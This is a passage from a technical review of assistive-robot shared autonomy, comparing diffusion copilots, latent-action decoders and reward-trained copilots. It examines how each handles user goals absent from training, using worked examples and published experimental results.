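With heavier noise, ᾱ = 0.8, the command shrinks to √0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.27 and the noise has a spread of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Zero is now only 0.6 spreads below the command, so the noise pushes the action to the left of zero about 27% of the time. Near zero the denoiser can move the action to either cluster, which makes the final split about 71% right and 29% left. Within either cluster, the command has a weight of only about 4% because the noise is much wider than the cluster, so the action lands near 0.98 or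 −0.97. A user who wanted a gentle push to the right usually gets a hard push to the right and sometimes a hard push to the left.

The average of these hard pushes is about 0.41, which is closer to the user's 0.3 than the 0.65 from light noise. A machine with a lot of inertia, such as a spacecraft, responds to thrust accumulated over many steps, so alternating hard pushes might take it roughly where the user intended. A robot hand near a full cup could spill it with a single hard push. Even the spacecraft probably loses the benefit of averaging as it drifts toward a familiar landing site, because the demonstrators' actions there increasingly agree and the other cluster disappears.

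In this example, the copilot almost never outputs a single action between −0.3 and 0.3, whatever the user commands, so aiming off-target to compensate rarely works. With light noise, getting 0.3 from the right-hand cluster would take a command of about −0.41, but the copilot moves a command that far left to the left-hand cluster and outputs about −0.70.

The strength of the pull depends on how closely the demonstrators agreed. If each cluster had a spread of 0.5 instead of 0.1, light noise would move the command only from 0.3 to about 0.32. A copilot trained on experts who perform a task very consistently therefore corrects deviations more strongly.

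Real copilots will not match these figures, because their actions have several components and a trained network only approximates the exact result, particularly for combinations of state and action absent from its training data. But the example's noise levels are realistic. Yoneda and colleagues used γ = 0.4 for the spacecraft tasks and γ = 0.2 for Block Pushing, which correspond to ᾱ of roughly 0.76 and 0.97 if their noise schedule takes its usual form.

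### What simulated users show

The even split between corners in 2D Control, with γ near 1, matches the example. Yoneda and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of demonstration for each corner, so the split reflects the balance of the data. If four fifths of the demonstrations had gone to the right-hand corner, the copilot would presumably have taken most users there.

In Lunar Lander and Lunar Reacher, simulated users who know the goal succeed more often as γ increases, then less often as it increases further. Each figure in the table covers 300 episodes.

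| Task and simulated user | Success alone (γ = 0) | Success at γ = 0.4 | Success at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, noisy | 20.7% | 68.0% | 29.0% |
| Lunar Lander, laggy | 21.3% | 75.0% | 26.3% |
| Lunar Lander, no commands | 0.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| Lunar Lander, expert | 77.7% | 78.7% | 29.3% |
| Lunar Reacher, noisy | 14.3% | 45.3% | 30.7% |
| Lunar Reacher, laggy | 30.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
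| Lunar Reacher, no commands | 0.0% | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| Lunar Reacher, expert | 49.3% | 55.0% | 28.7% |

At γ = 1, the success rate doesn't depend on who is flying. An expert and a user who never touches the controls both succeed about 30% of the time, because the copilot happens to pick the right place that often. At γ = 0.4, the user's commands clearly affect the success rate. In Lunar Lander, the laggy user succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 27% for the user who gives no commands.

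At γ = 1, the expert crashed in 15% of Lunar Lander episodes, about the same as the 12% when it flew alone. But floats, in which the craft stays intact without completing the task, rose from 10% to 55%, so the craft was often flying safely without getting where the expert was trying to take it.

Floating can make landings in the wrong place hard to detect. Block Pushing avoids this ambiguity because an episode ends when the block enters either zone, so the share of episodes that ended in the wrong zone is 100% minus the shares of correct arrivals and timeouts.

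| Simulated user | Correct zone: alone, γ = 0.2, γ = 1 | Wrong zone: alone, γ = 0.2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 62.3%, 75.7%, 52.7% | 0.3%, 4.3%, 41.7% |
| Laggy | 42.0%, 74.3%, 53.3% | 0.0%, 4.3%, 41.0% |
| Expert | 99.0%, 94.7%, 51.0% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 43.3% |

For the noisy and laggy users, the recommended setting of γ = 0.2 produces about 4 percentage points of steering. Both still do better overall because far fewer of their episodes time out. The expert has little to gain, and at this setting the copilot only slows it down. With full copilot influence, even the expert ends in the wrong zone 43% of the time.

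These drawbacks are modest at the recommended settings, and they appear in the easiest case for the method, where the demonstrations cover both zones equally well.

### What people show

Seventeen people flew both spacecraft tasks, with 10 practice episodes and 10 test episodes per condition. The copilot raised their success rate from 1.8% to 32.4% in Lunar Lander and from 17.1% to 34.7% in Lunar Reacher, both statistically significant improvements. But it helped people much less than it helped the simulated users. In Lunar Lander, people still crashed or flew out of bounds in 61% of assisted episodes, compared with under 10% for the laggy and noisy programs. With so many episodes ending this way, the experiment could show little about where the copilot would take a person who stayed in the air. When McMahan and colleagues tested a copilot of the same design, people landed on wrong pads,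 and the copilot failed on the more precise Reacher arm.

Yoneda and colleagues also ran a test on a real robot arm. Fourteen people watched a video feed and used two joysticks to lower a ring onto one of two posts. Without help, they succeeded 89% of the time. The copilot raised this to 100% and cut the average episode from 209 steps to 144.

Participants rated the copilot higher than direct control on being helpful, consistent, collaborative and trustworthy, but not on being responsive. The researchers think this is because the copilot often strongly corrected what they call unreasonable inputs, such as "going away from any of the goal locations." Moving away from both posts is a mistake when they are the only goals, but a user who wanted to put the ring on the table or on a third post would have to do it. Adding a third post that appeared in no demonstration would have tested how the copilot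 handles an unfamiliar goal, and the strong corrections suggest that users would have struggled to reach it.

### An assumption that excludes new goals

All these experiments test hidden goals, since the demonstrations covered the same range of goals as the tests. This fits the assumption by Yoneda and colleagues that the "latent intent of the user has non-zero likelihood under the distribution" that the model learns from demonstrations. A user whose goal is absent from the demonstrations is outside the method's stated scope, so poor results for such a user would not contradict the paper.

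Read literally, though, the assumption is too weak. In the two-cluster example, a command of 0.3 is 7 standard deviations from the center of the right-hand cluster. Its likelihood under that cluster's bell curve is non-zero, about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ times the likelihood at the center, yet the copilot still moves the command to 0.65. A user can keep an action only if it is reasonably common in the demonstrations for that particular state.

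Some actions toward an absent goal are still common in the demonstrations. If a user is heading for a landing site between two trained ones, the pull would begin only where the demonstrators' paths separated. The pull would also be weaker for goals close to familiar ones, because the correction within a cluster is proportional to the distance from its center. In the example with light noise, a user who wants 0.9 gets about 0.95, a difference few people would notice.

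### Does a small γ solve the problem?

One possible remedy is to lower γ so that the copilot makes only small changes, which a user with a new goal should be able to tolerate.

The two-cluster example can test this with two users who both command 0.3. Ana has a new goal and wants 0.3. Ben has a familiar goal and wants 1, but has pushed too gently. The table shows each user's average remaining error when the correction moves the action to the right-hand cluster, and the chance that it moves the action to the left-hand cluster instead.

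| Noise setting | Average executed action | Ana's error (wants 0.3) | Ben's error (wants 1) | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0% |
| ᾱ = 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 | under 0.1% |
| ᾱ = 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1% |
| ᾱ = 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 10% |
| ᾱ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 29% |

The two errors always add up to 0.7 because the same movement that helps Ben harms Ana by an equal amount. A setting of 0.999 hardly disturbs Ana, but it leaves Ben with more than 90% of his mistake.

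A small γ does nearly eliminate jumps to the far cluster, which are bad for both users. Ben is better off at 0.95 than at 0.8 if a push in the wrong direction would be dangerous, and this is why success peaks at a moderate γ in the experiments. This is a good reason to avoid high values, but it doesn't show that some low value gives useful help on familiar goals without interfering with new ones.

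Choosing γ is also difficult in practice, because nobody can tune it for an absent goal without first knowing what the goal is. Yoneda and colleagues found the best settings, 0.4 for the spacecraft and 0.2 for the block, by measuring success on goals that the demonstrations covered. A setting that works well for familiar goals will generally make substantial corrections, since otherwise it would not have improved success.

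The user could control γ, perhaps with a dial, so Ana could turn the copilot down when she notices the pull. She would then have to fly or reach with little help, which is safe only if she can manage the machine alone, and most participants in the Lunar Lander study could not.

### Removing the random jumps

*FlashBack*, by Sun and colleagues, keeps the basic idea but adds no noise. It treats the user's command as an expert action that is already noisy, and the noise level it assumes plays the role of γ. A consistency model then maps the command directly to a clean action. To build this model, Sun and colleagues first train an ordinary diffusion model that follows a fixed path from noisy to clean actions in many small steps. They then train a second network, the consistency model, to give the same endpoint from any two neighboring points on a path, so that it can skip the steps between.

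The new copilot's main benefit is speed. In Lunar Lander, it needs one pass through its network and 1 to 2 milliseconds per correction, while the older copilot needed up to 24 passes and 10 to 19 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues also argue that the new copilot handles the user's intent better. They write that fresh noise "can push the outcome into undesirable modes," whereas a fixed path leads to the nearest expert action.

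Their argument rests on a formula for the ideal denoiser, which is a weighted average of all the recorded actions, with nearby actions weighted most:

D(x; σ) = Σ N(x; y_i, σ²) · y_i / Σ N(x; y_i, σ²)

Here x is the command, the y_i are the recorded actions, and N is a bell curve that falls off with distance at a rate set by the noise level σ. The nearest action gets almost all the weight when σ is small, but distant actions also count when σ is large, so "nearest" is then only an approximation.

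In the two-cluster example, the heavier setting of ᾱ = 0.8 corresponds to σ = 0.5. An exact consistency model at that level would turn a command of 0.3 into about 0.86 every time. This removes the 29% chance of a hard push to the left, which helps a user who wants +1. A user who wants 0.3 also avoids the push to the left, but now gets a strong push to the right at every step, because the copilot consistently moves the command toward the closer familiar action.

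A second version of the system also tells the corrector where the user seems to be heading. A separate network predicts the state that would follow from the user's command, and the corrector receives the direction of that change along with the current state. Success then stayed flat as the assumed noise level rose, instead of peaking and falling. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the second version better preserves the user's intent.

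The tests do not fully support that interpretation. The landing pad was fixed, and the copilot received the position of the hole or socket in the simulated insertion tasks, so a copilot that did the task itself would succeed in all of them. The flat curve does show that the extra input makes performance less sensitive to the noise setting. It is unclear whether the input lets a user go somewhere the demonstrations never went, because a direction that no demonstrator took from a given state is as absent from the training data as the action itself. The researchers also report that the predictions become less useful once the simulated user's error setting reaches 0.5.

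The system performs well on familiar goals, with exceptions. A noisy simulated user inserted a peg in 24.0% of attempts alone, 28.3% with the older copilot and 71.7% with the new one. For a "slow" user, whose commands point the right way but are too weak, the older copilot did better in Lunar Lander, at 92.7% against 80.3% for the new one. On a real robot arm, the version with the predicted direction raised ten people's success rate from 66.7% to 83.3% at inserting pegs, and from 53.3% to 83.3% at carrying a cup of beans past obstacles without spilling.

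The cup task comes closest to testing intent, since each person chose the order in which to carry the cup to three marked targets. But the demonstrations covered the same three targets, so none was held out, and the published results include the number of spills but not how often the cup went toward the wrong target.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a future system could adjust how strongly it corrects each user, intervening less when an action seems competent. This would help skilled users with familiar goals but could backfire with new ones. If the system measures competence by resemblance to expert demonstrations, it will treat a skillful move toward a new goal as a bad move toward an old one and correct it more strongly. Avoiding this would require a measure of competence that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

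### Using the user's past actions

The copilots described so far correct each command without using earlier ones. *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) plans a whole sequence of actions and makes it consistent with what the user has already done. It "seeds" the diffusion process with the user's actions, so that denoising starts from them instead of from pure noise. It also "inpaints" around them, holding the user's actions fixed and filling in the rest of the plan to match, as an image-editing model fills in a missing part of a picture.

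Using past commands should help a great deal with hidden goals. In the two-cluster example at the heavier noise level, a single command of 0.3 is about 10 times as likely to come from a user who wants +1 as from one who wants −1. If the errors in successive commands are independent, three such commands are about 1,000 times as likely to come from the user who wants +1. A copilot that combined them would almost never jump to the left.

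The same calculation works poorly for new goals because it compares only the two familiar ones. When the user asks for 0.3 three times in a row, each request raises the probability the copilot assigns to +1. A robot with a fixed list of objects makes the same mistake when the user wants something that isn't on the list. Memory therefore reduces the pull toward the wrong familiar goal but may strengthen the pull toward the nearest one.

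Inpainting could behave better than this calculation suggests. Three gentle pushes in a row may not resemble any demonstrated sequence, and a model forced to continue them might produce more gentle pushes. It might just as easily return to a familiar pattern as soon as the fixed part ends. Only a test with a goal absent from training can show which happens.

The published summary reports better performance in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks but mentions no held-out goal. Wizwand's listing *Goal Navigation on MetaDrive 4-Goal* gives figures for driving to one of four goals, but they are provisional because software extracted them.

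| Condition | Reached the goal | Crashed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Copilot without history | 20.0% | 12.0% | 68.0% |
| DiSCo, best setting | 47.1% | 50.0% | 2.9% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two. If the figures are right, the copilot without history usually kept the car from crashing but didn't get it to the user's goal. DiSCo more than doubled the success rate, but crashes quadrupled. Some of the 68% may have been trips to the wrong goal, which would be good evidence that history reduces steering among familiar goals. They may also have been timeouts, and the listing doesn't include a rate of wrong arrivals.

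### Leaving position to the user

*HITL-D* (Zilka, Khlynovskiy and colleagues, 2026) divides the controls between the user and a diffusion model. The user moves a robot hand through space with three joystick axes, and the model decides only how the hand is turned. The model predicts an angle from the hand's position and a three-dimensional scan of the scene, then gradually turns the hand toward it. The user never has to switch control modes.

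In this design, the copilot cannot steer the hand toward the wrong object, because it has no control over position. The hand's position follows the user's commands exactly, but the user gives no command for its orientation.

Zilka and colleagues tested the system with 12 able-bodied people, who unstacked cubes, put a screwdriver in a cup and fitted a cross into a matching hole. The model had learned each task from a single demonstration. Participants took 63 seconds on average, compared with 98 for ordinary two-mode control and 108 for another method that changes how the joystick axes map to the robot's hand. The success rate was 99.1%, compared with 93.5% and 88.0% respectively, and participants rated the workload lower.

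These tasks are familiar, with the robot and objects starting in the same positions for everyone and no held-out goal. Unlike DiSCo, the system doesn't use the user's past behavior. Zilka and colleagues limited its memory to one observation because people move unpredictably and older observations are little help in predicting what they will do next.

One participant nevertheless had trouble with the design when using a new technique for a demonstrated goal. Under ordinary control, this person had found a way to pick up the screwdriver by gripping it so lightly that it swung down to vertical between the robot's fingers. This didn't work when the diffusion model was turning the hand, but the participant kept trying it and needed repeated resets, which produced the only outlying times for that task.

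A new goal could cause more serious trouble. Someone who had used the system to carry a cup upright might want to pour from it. They could move the cup to the right place, but they couldn't tip it unless the model happened to predict the right angle. This would obstruct the user without steering them toward another goal. A button that returned control of the angle would fix the problem, but it would also bring back the mode switching that the system was designed to remove.

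## What a latent-action interface cannot express

*HITL-D* takes only the angle of the robot's hand out of the user's control. Latent-action interfaces restrict the user's control of the whole arm. A decoder turns each position of a two-axis joystick into a motion of all seven joints, so the user can't command a motion that the decoder can't produce.

### Training the decoder

Someone, often a caregiver, first guides the arm by hand through useful tasks while the robot records its state s and its joint velocities a. Researchers then train two networks together. An encoder compresses the seven velocities into two numbers, the latent action z. A decoder φ takes z and the state and tries to recover the original velocities. Losey and colleagues train the pair to minimize

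‖a − φ(z, s)‖² + λ · KL[N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1)]

The first term penalizes errors in the recovered motion. In the second term, μ and σ are the center and spread that the encoder assigns to z, and KL measures how far they are from those of a standard bell curve. This term, weighted by λ, discourages irregular codes, so a small tilt of the joystick is less likely to make the arm jump. After training, the joystick replaces the encoder as the source of z. None of their studies used more than 20 minutes of demonstrations.

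This objective rewards the decoder only for reproducing demonstrated motions. Losey and colleagues likewise define an interface as controllable if the user can drive the arm between any two states that appear in the demonstrations, whether or not the user can reach any other state.

### A goal the joystick can't reach

Suppose a decoder with one control axis learned from demonstrations in which the robot's hand always moved along the same straight line. Pushing the joystick right moves the hand forward along the line, pushing left moves it back, and pushing harder moves it faster. The user wants to reach an object 1 m away, in a direction 30° off the line. The closest the hand can get to the object is sin 30° = 0.5 m, after traveling cos 30° ≈ 0.87 m along the line.

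A corrector trained on the same demonstrations would also pull the hand toward the line, but its user could command a sideways motion. A low forward diffusion ratio would preserve some of that motion, and a ratio of zero would preserve all of it. The decoder has no equivalent setting because no joystick position produces sideways motion. The robot also gets less evidence that something is wrong, since even a frustrated user's inputs are ordinary joystick positions that decode to ordinary motions.

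For some new goals, though, a latent-action decoder works better than a diffusion corrector. A corrector trained on hard pushes to the left and right almost never produces a gentle one. A one-axis decoder that reproduces both hard pushes must also produce every push between them, because its output changes continuously as the joystick moves. The gentle push may occupy only a small part of the joystick's range, but a patient user can find it. So a decoder can handle a goal that needs a blend of demonstrated motions, but it fails completely when the goal needs a motion outside its range.

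When two input axes control seven joints, the motions available at any moment form at most a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space. The surface changes as the arm moves, so a sequence of motions can sometimes achieve what no single motion can, just as a driver can shift a car sideways by steering back and forth. But the training doesn't encourage such maneuvers, and the user would have to discover them.

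A decoder on its own mostly obstructs users rather than steering them, because they can let go of the joystick if they dislike the motion. But they may still have no useful input to give. Losey and colleagues saw this when they added a second network to match joystick directions to each person's expectations. One version learned only from the few motions each of the ten participants had labeled. In the worst cases, people could not steer around an obstacle because no joystick input produced the direction they wanted. Adding general rules, such as requiring opposite inputs to cancel out, made the controls much easier to use.

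### What state, images and language add

Giving the decoder the arm's state lets the same joystick position produce different motions in different places. In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a five-joint arm had learned to trace a sine wave with a single control axis. The researchers searched for the latent actions that would best move the hand between 1,000 random pairs of points on the wave. The average error was 0.94 without the state and 0.05 with it. The state lets the hand follow a curve, but the user can still move it only along that one curve, and the test used only points on the curve.

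State-dependent controls are also risky when the arm enters configurations absent from the demonstrations. *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* reports that the controls became erratic in such configurations. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while trying to pour flour and couldn't get it back to the task. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) warns that a learned mapping can confidently turn an unfamiliar input into an extremely wrong motion, and proposes measuring the decoder's uncertainty to catch such cases.

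*Learning Visually Guided Latent Actions for Assistive Teleoperation* (Karamcheti, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) uses an object detector to give the decoder each object's type and position from images. If someone moves a cup, the decoder can adjust the reaching motion without anyone entering the new position by hand. But even when the detector recognizes a new object, the decoder also needs to have learned what a user might do with it.

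Language helps when several tasks start from the same state. A hand next to a milk jug might be about to lift it, slide it or pour from it, and two axes can't cover all three. In *LILA* (Karamcheti, Srivastava et al., 2021), the user types an instruction, and the two axes then control a set of motions specific to that task, but only if the task was in the training data. The system replaces each new instruction with the closest one from training. This works well for rewording, as when "yellow in purple" led to the instruction for putting the banana in the purple basket. But a request for an untrained task gives the user the controls for a trained one. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that the user can stop the arm.

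### A joystick that changes meaning

In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) wanted one joystick to work both for reaching tofu and for cutting it. Their robot has a list of goals and a belief b, the probability it assigns to each goal. The decoder φ(z, s, b) takes this belief as an extra input. While the robot is unsure of the goal, the joystick moves the arm between goals. Once the robot is confident in one goal, the same axes control finer details, such as the angle of the fork.

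The robot also adds its own motion toward the listed goals, weighted by their probabilities:

a = (1 − β) · φ(z, s, b) + β · Σ b(g) · (g − s)

Here β is the arbitration weight and g − s points from the arm's current state to goal g. Jeon and colleagues prove a convergence result for β = ½. Let g* be the user's true goal and ‖e‖ the arm's distance from it. The distance is sure to shrink whenever

b(g*) · ‖e‖ > σ_h + (1 − b(g*)) · σ_r

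where σ_h is the largest motion the decoder can command and σ_r is the distance to the farthest other goal. The condition allows for the worst case, in which the user's inputs push directly away from the goal. For example, let σ_h be 0.1 and σ_r be 0.5. If the robot gives the true goal a probability of 0.5, the arm is sure to approach only while it is more than 0.7 away. At a probability of 0.9, this threshold falls to about 0.17. A confident and correct robot therefore brings the arm close to the goal even if the user is clumsy.

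If the true goal isn't on the list, b(g*) is zero, so the left side of the condition is zero while the right side is positive. The condition therefore never holds, and the result guarantees nothing about the user's goal. For a fixed belief, the robot's own motion always points toward the probability-weighted average of the listed goals' positions, and the same reasoning guarantees that the arm ends up within σ_h of that average whatever the user does.

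Suppose the robot assigns all probability to the cup as the user's goal, but the user wants a bottle 50 cm to the cup's left that isn't on the robot's list of goals. Through the decoder, the user can move the hand at up to 20 cm per second. The robot adds a pull toward the cup that grows with distance, so it is 10 cm per second at 10 cm from the cup and 20 cm per second at 20 cm. If the user pushes left at full strength, the hand stops 20 cm from the cup, where the two motions cancel, and is still 30 cm short of the bottle. If the user lets go, the pull returns the hand to the cup. Without the pull, the interface could still obstruct the user, but it would not steer the hand toward the wrong object.

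#### Keeping other goals within reach

The changing controls can also trap a user whose goals are all on the list. Once the robot is confident about the left-hand cup, the joystick controls how to grasp that cup, and there may be no input left that moves the arm to the right-hand one. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss:

L = ‖a − φ(z, s, b)‖² + λ · Σ p(g) · log p(g)

For a given state and belief, p(g) is the share of latent actions that move the arm toward goal g. With two cups, the sum of p(g) ln p(g) over the goals is 0 if every joystick position leads to the same cup and about −0.69 if half the positions lead to each cup. Training minimizes a loss that includes this sum, so it favors decoders that keep both cups reachable.

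In a test, simulated users headed for one cup and switched to the other after 3, 6 or 9 steps. Users who switched late could not steer away from the first cup when the decoder was trained with the ordinary loss, but they could when the extra term was added. That term sums over listed goals only, however, so it does not train the decoder to keep an unlisted bottle reachable.

Jeon and colleagues reuse old motions for a goal added to the list after training. When a new cup appears, the robot converts its position relative to that cup into the matching position relative to a familiar cup, decodes the joystick input there, and converts the resulting motion back. In tests with simulated users on a real arm, the final error was about 11% of the distance between the two cups, plus a small constant. Without the conversion, the arm always reached for the familiar cup, so the error equaled the full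 distance. The method works for a familiar task in a new place if the robot is given the new goal's location, but it can't produce a motion that nobody demonstrated.

### Tests with new positions, objects and tasks

The original studies mostly tested familiar goals. In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, ten people used a decoder to position a fork above one of three marshmallows and succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. They were faster and used the joystick less than people in an earlier dataset who had ordinary controls and strong assistance toward listed goals. The decoder had learned to keep the fork above the plate, which probably explains part of the advantage but would have hindered anyone reaching for a glass beside the plate.

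Eleven people then used a decoder trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations to make a mock apple pie. They practiced each part, and the researchers moved the bowl and the recycling bin before the full recipe. Participants finished significantly faster than when they controlled the robot's hand directly. The published description doesn't compare the new positions with those in the demonstrations, so the test may have involved only hidden goals.

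The visual study by Karamcheti and colleagues varied novelty more systematically. A decoder with a single control axis learned to push four objects in four directions (south, southwest, west and east). The researchers then added a fifth object, which the arm had to push south, push southeast or circle around. All three tasks came with demonstrations, one to five in simulation and three on the real arm, and the detector had already been trained on images of the object. The tests therefore measure how quickly a decoder learns a new task and don't show what it does without training on that task.

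Training on earlier tasks can make a decoder worse at a new one. In the simulated circling task, with a single circling demonstration, a decoder also trained on the 40 pushing demonstrations did much worse than one trained on the circling demonstration alone, possibly because one circle among 40 pushes has little influence on the average reconstruction error. From the second circling demonstration onward, the decoder with the extra training did better. For the two pushing tasks, the earlier training helped from the first demonstration.

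Nine people, eight of whom had operated robots before, then tried the tasks on a real arm. They generally succeeded with the detector-based decoder and preferred it, but direct control did surprisingly well, particularly for pushing the new object south. The researchers suggest as possible reasons that three demonstrations were too few for the decoder and that a straight push takes only a few direct commands.

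*LILA* covered five breakfast tasks, such as moving a cereal bowl and pouring marbles into a cup. Ten students used it on two tasks each, and it significantly outperformed both direct control and a robot that followed the instruction on its own. It trained on 15 demonstrations per task, half as many as the autonomous robot. It matched every instruction to the right task for four of the tasks, but only 67% of the instructions for pouring into the bowl. Without language, the decoder couldn't complete any task, so the researchers left that version out of the study.

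Mehta, Parekh and Losey (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations*, instead sought coverage by having the robot practice alone in simulation, with rewards for getting close to objects and for putting them into states unlike those it had recently produced. The decoder then learns from this practice. Ten people used the trained decoder to clear clutter, pull a bowl closer, pour from a container and throw the container away, with the objects in positions that were new to the robot. They finished significantly faster than with direct control.

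This is the best evidence that people can use a decoder when objects are in positions it wasn't trained on. The decoder received each object's position as an input, and the robot had practiced in a simulated version of the scene. The researchers believe the survey results were inconclusive partly because the robot had also learned motions nobody wanted, such as pushing objects off the table.

A robot practicing on its own can also miss a goal by accident. In another test by Mehta and colleagues, a simulated user tried to reach three cups, but the robot had taught itself to reach only two of them. Its decoder performed worse than those trained on human demonstrations, even though the simulated user always chose the best available joystick input. Starting the robot's practice with human demonstrations of all three cups worked best.

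| Work | Test | Relation to the decoder's training | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* | Three marshmallows | Same task | Hidden |
| *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* | Cooking with bowl and bin moved | Same subtasks, positions possibly new | Hidden, possibly in-between or out of range |
| Jeon and colleagues | New cup | No demonstrations, but on the robot's list | Out of range |
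| Karamcheti and colleagues, visual study | New object, pushed south | Familiar push, a few demonstrations | Hidden |
| Karamcheti and colleagues, visual study | New object, pushed southeast | A few demonstrations | In-between without them |
| Karamcheti and colleagues, visual study | New object, circled | A few demonstrations | New kind of task without them |
| Karamcheti and colleagues, *LILA* | Five breakfast tasks | Same tasks, which users state in words | None of the four |
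| Mehta and colleagues | Table tasks with objects moved | Solo practice, new positions | In-between or out of range |
| Mehta and colleagues | Three cups | One missed in practice | In-between or out of range |

No one in these tests attempted a kind of task that the decoder hadn't been trained on. The researchers don't expect that to work. Losey and colleagues write that the user "cannot rely on latent actions" in that case, and *LILA* has no mechanism for unseen tasks.

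### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some newer systems replace the joystick. *From Human Hands to Robotic Limbs* (2025) describes a decoder controlled by the motion of the user's own arm, which carries far more information than a joystick's two axes. The decoder still produces only the kinds of robot motion it has learned, and many people who need an assistive arm can't move their own arms well enough to control it this way.

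*LAMS* (2025) replaces the decoder with a language model that chooses what the joystick's four directions do at each point in a task. It argues that latent-action decoders require costly data collection and are hard to adapt to new tasks. Because each direction drives an ordinary robot motion, a bad choice by the language model does not necessarily make a goal unreachable, as long as the user can override it. *SAPS* also keeps ordinary joystick control.

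"Latent action" now has a second meaning. In *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026), latent actions are internal codes for training autonomous robots, with no joystick involved. Codes of 32 numbers worked best overall. On a benchmark with two arms and 14 joints, performance was 0.856 with 32 numbers and 0.802 with 8. We can infer little from these results about an interface that must fit everything into two numbers.

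### Switching to direct control

For new tasks, Losey and colleagues propose that the user switch off the decoder and control the robot's hand directly. The robot then adds a recording of the completed task to its demonstrations for retraining. Direct control removes the limit on range, since the user can command every direction and angle of the hand, though not all at once.

When the decoder can't produce the motion a user wants, the user has to go back to the slow direct control it was meant to replace. Losey and colleagues compared the two interfaces with two men with disabilities, who had two and three years of experience with assistive arms. Working remotely over video, each man had to stab a marshmallow, scoop it through icing and dip it in sprinkles. Each took more than five minutes with direct control and less than two with latent actions. One said the new controls were "way easier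 in probably every aspect." The faster system also pulled the arm toward listed goals, so the decoder doesn't account for all of the time saved. A user whose goal is missing from both the list and the training recordings loses both kinds of help.

How much work direct control takes depends on the task. A straight push needs few commands, which is why direct control did well in the visual study, while tasks that combine reaching, tilting and pouring need repeated mode switches. Some users may also accept the extra work. Participants in the cooking study found latent actions easier but enjoyed the freedom of direct control, and they didn't clearly prefer either.

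Switching also depends on the user realizing that the decoder is the problem. When the robot's hand stops half a meter from an object, a novice may assume that some untried joystick movement will get it there. And if the decoder has already put the arm in an awkward position, as it did for the participant with the flour, the user must first move it out manually.

Retraining would spare the user from switching the next time, but Losey and colleagues caution that the robot has to determine when it has enough data for the new task, and that learning the task may disrupt motions the user already relies on. The joystick still has only two axes, so each added task has to share them with the old ones unless the decoder can identify the intended task from the state, an image or an instruction.

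## Copilots trained by reward, with and without a goal

A latent-action decoder can produce only motions like the ones in its demonstrations. A copilot trained by reward can execute any action the machine allows, but its limits come from the reward. If the user has a goal the reward didn't cover, the copilot may treat a good command as a bad one.

Some copilots are rewarded for reaching the user's goal, some only for operating safely, and some for giving the user more control over what happens.

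### Executing the closest acceptable action

The copilot of Reddy and colleagues learns a value Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The reward has two parts. The designers write the first part in advance to suit every user. In Lunar Lander, it penalizes speed and tilt. The second part is feedback at the end of each episode, which is a large bonus for landing at the intended site or a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds.

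At run time the copilot scores all six possible actions, which combine the main engine (on or off) with the steering (left, right or neither). It accepts an action only if

Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions. The tolerance α runs from 0 to 1. At 0 only the best action is acceptable, and at 1 they all are. The copilot then executes the acceptable action that shares the most settings with the user's command.

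Suppose the user wants to inspect something floating above and to the right, a goal that never earned a reward. The correct command is to fire the main engine and steer right. The copilot has learned only about landing, so its values might look like this, with α at 0.6 and a threshold of 40:

| Action | Value | Value above the worst | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine off, no steering | 90 | 100 | Yes |
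| Engine off, left | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| Engine off, right | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| Engine on, right (the user's command) | 25 | 35 | No |
| Engine on, no steering | 20 | 30 | No |
| Engine on, left | −10 | 0 | No |

The closest acceptable action is to steer right with the engine off. The craft moves right but sinks, and the user can't climb by repeating the command. Raising α to 0.65 would let the command through, but it would also let through the same command from a confused beginner who wants to land and has pressed the wrong key, because the rule applies identically to both users.

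The rule depends on the relative values of the actions, not on the size of the differences between them. If the values ran only from 89 to 90, with the same proportions between them, the copilot would still block the command, although obeying it would make almost no difference, even for landing. But if the worst action caused an immediate crash and had a value of −200, the user's command would lie 78% of the way from worst to best, and the copilot would accept it. The user could therefore have less freedom in calm flight than in danger.

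The command also affects the values, since the network receives it as an input. In training, steering right usually meant the landing site was on the right. A user with a new goal steers right for a different reason, but the copilot has learned only the link from training. Comparing values across many goals, as McMahan and colleagues do, is one way to avoid judging every command by a single task.

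### What the experiments say about new users and new goals

Reddy and colleagues tested whether a copilot trained with one simulated user could help another. Besides the laggy and noisy users, they built a "sensor" user that fires only the side thrusters, toward the landing site, and ignores gravity. This user always fails alone. It landed successfully in 46% of episodes with a copilot trained alongside it, 10% with one trained alongside the noisy user, and 0% with one trained alongside the laggy user.

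Transfer between the laggy and noisy users worked better, probably because both are corrupted versions of the same expert. A copilot trained without a user helped the laggy user succeed 29% of the time, about the same as the 31% with a copilot trained with that user. But it reduced the noisy user's success rate from 15% alone to 4%. The copilot evidently learns what a particular kind of user means by a command, along with some general flying skill. Only the flying skill is likely to carry over to a user with a new goal.

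None of these experiments tested a copilot on a goal withheld from training. Schaff and Walter also point out that the method trains a separate copilot for each task, and that asking for feedback after every episode may burden users.

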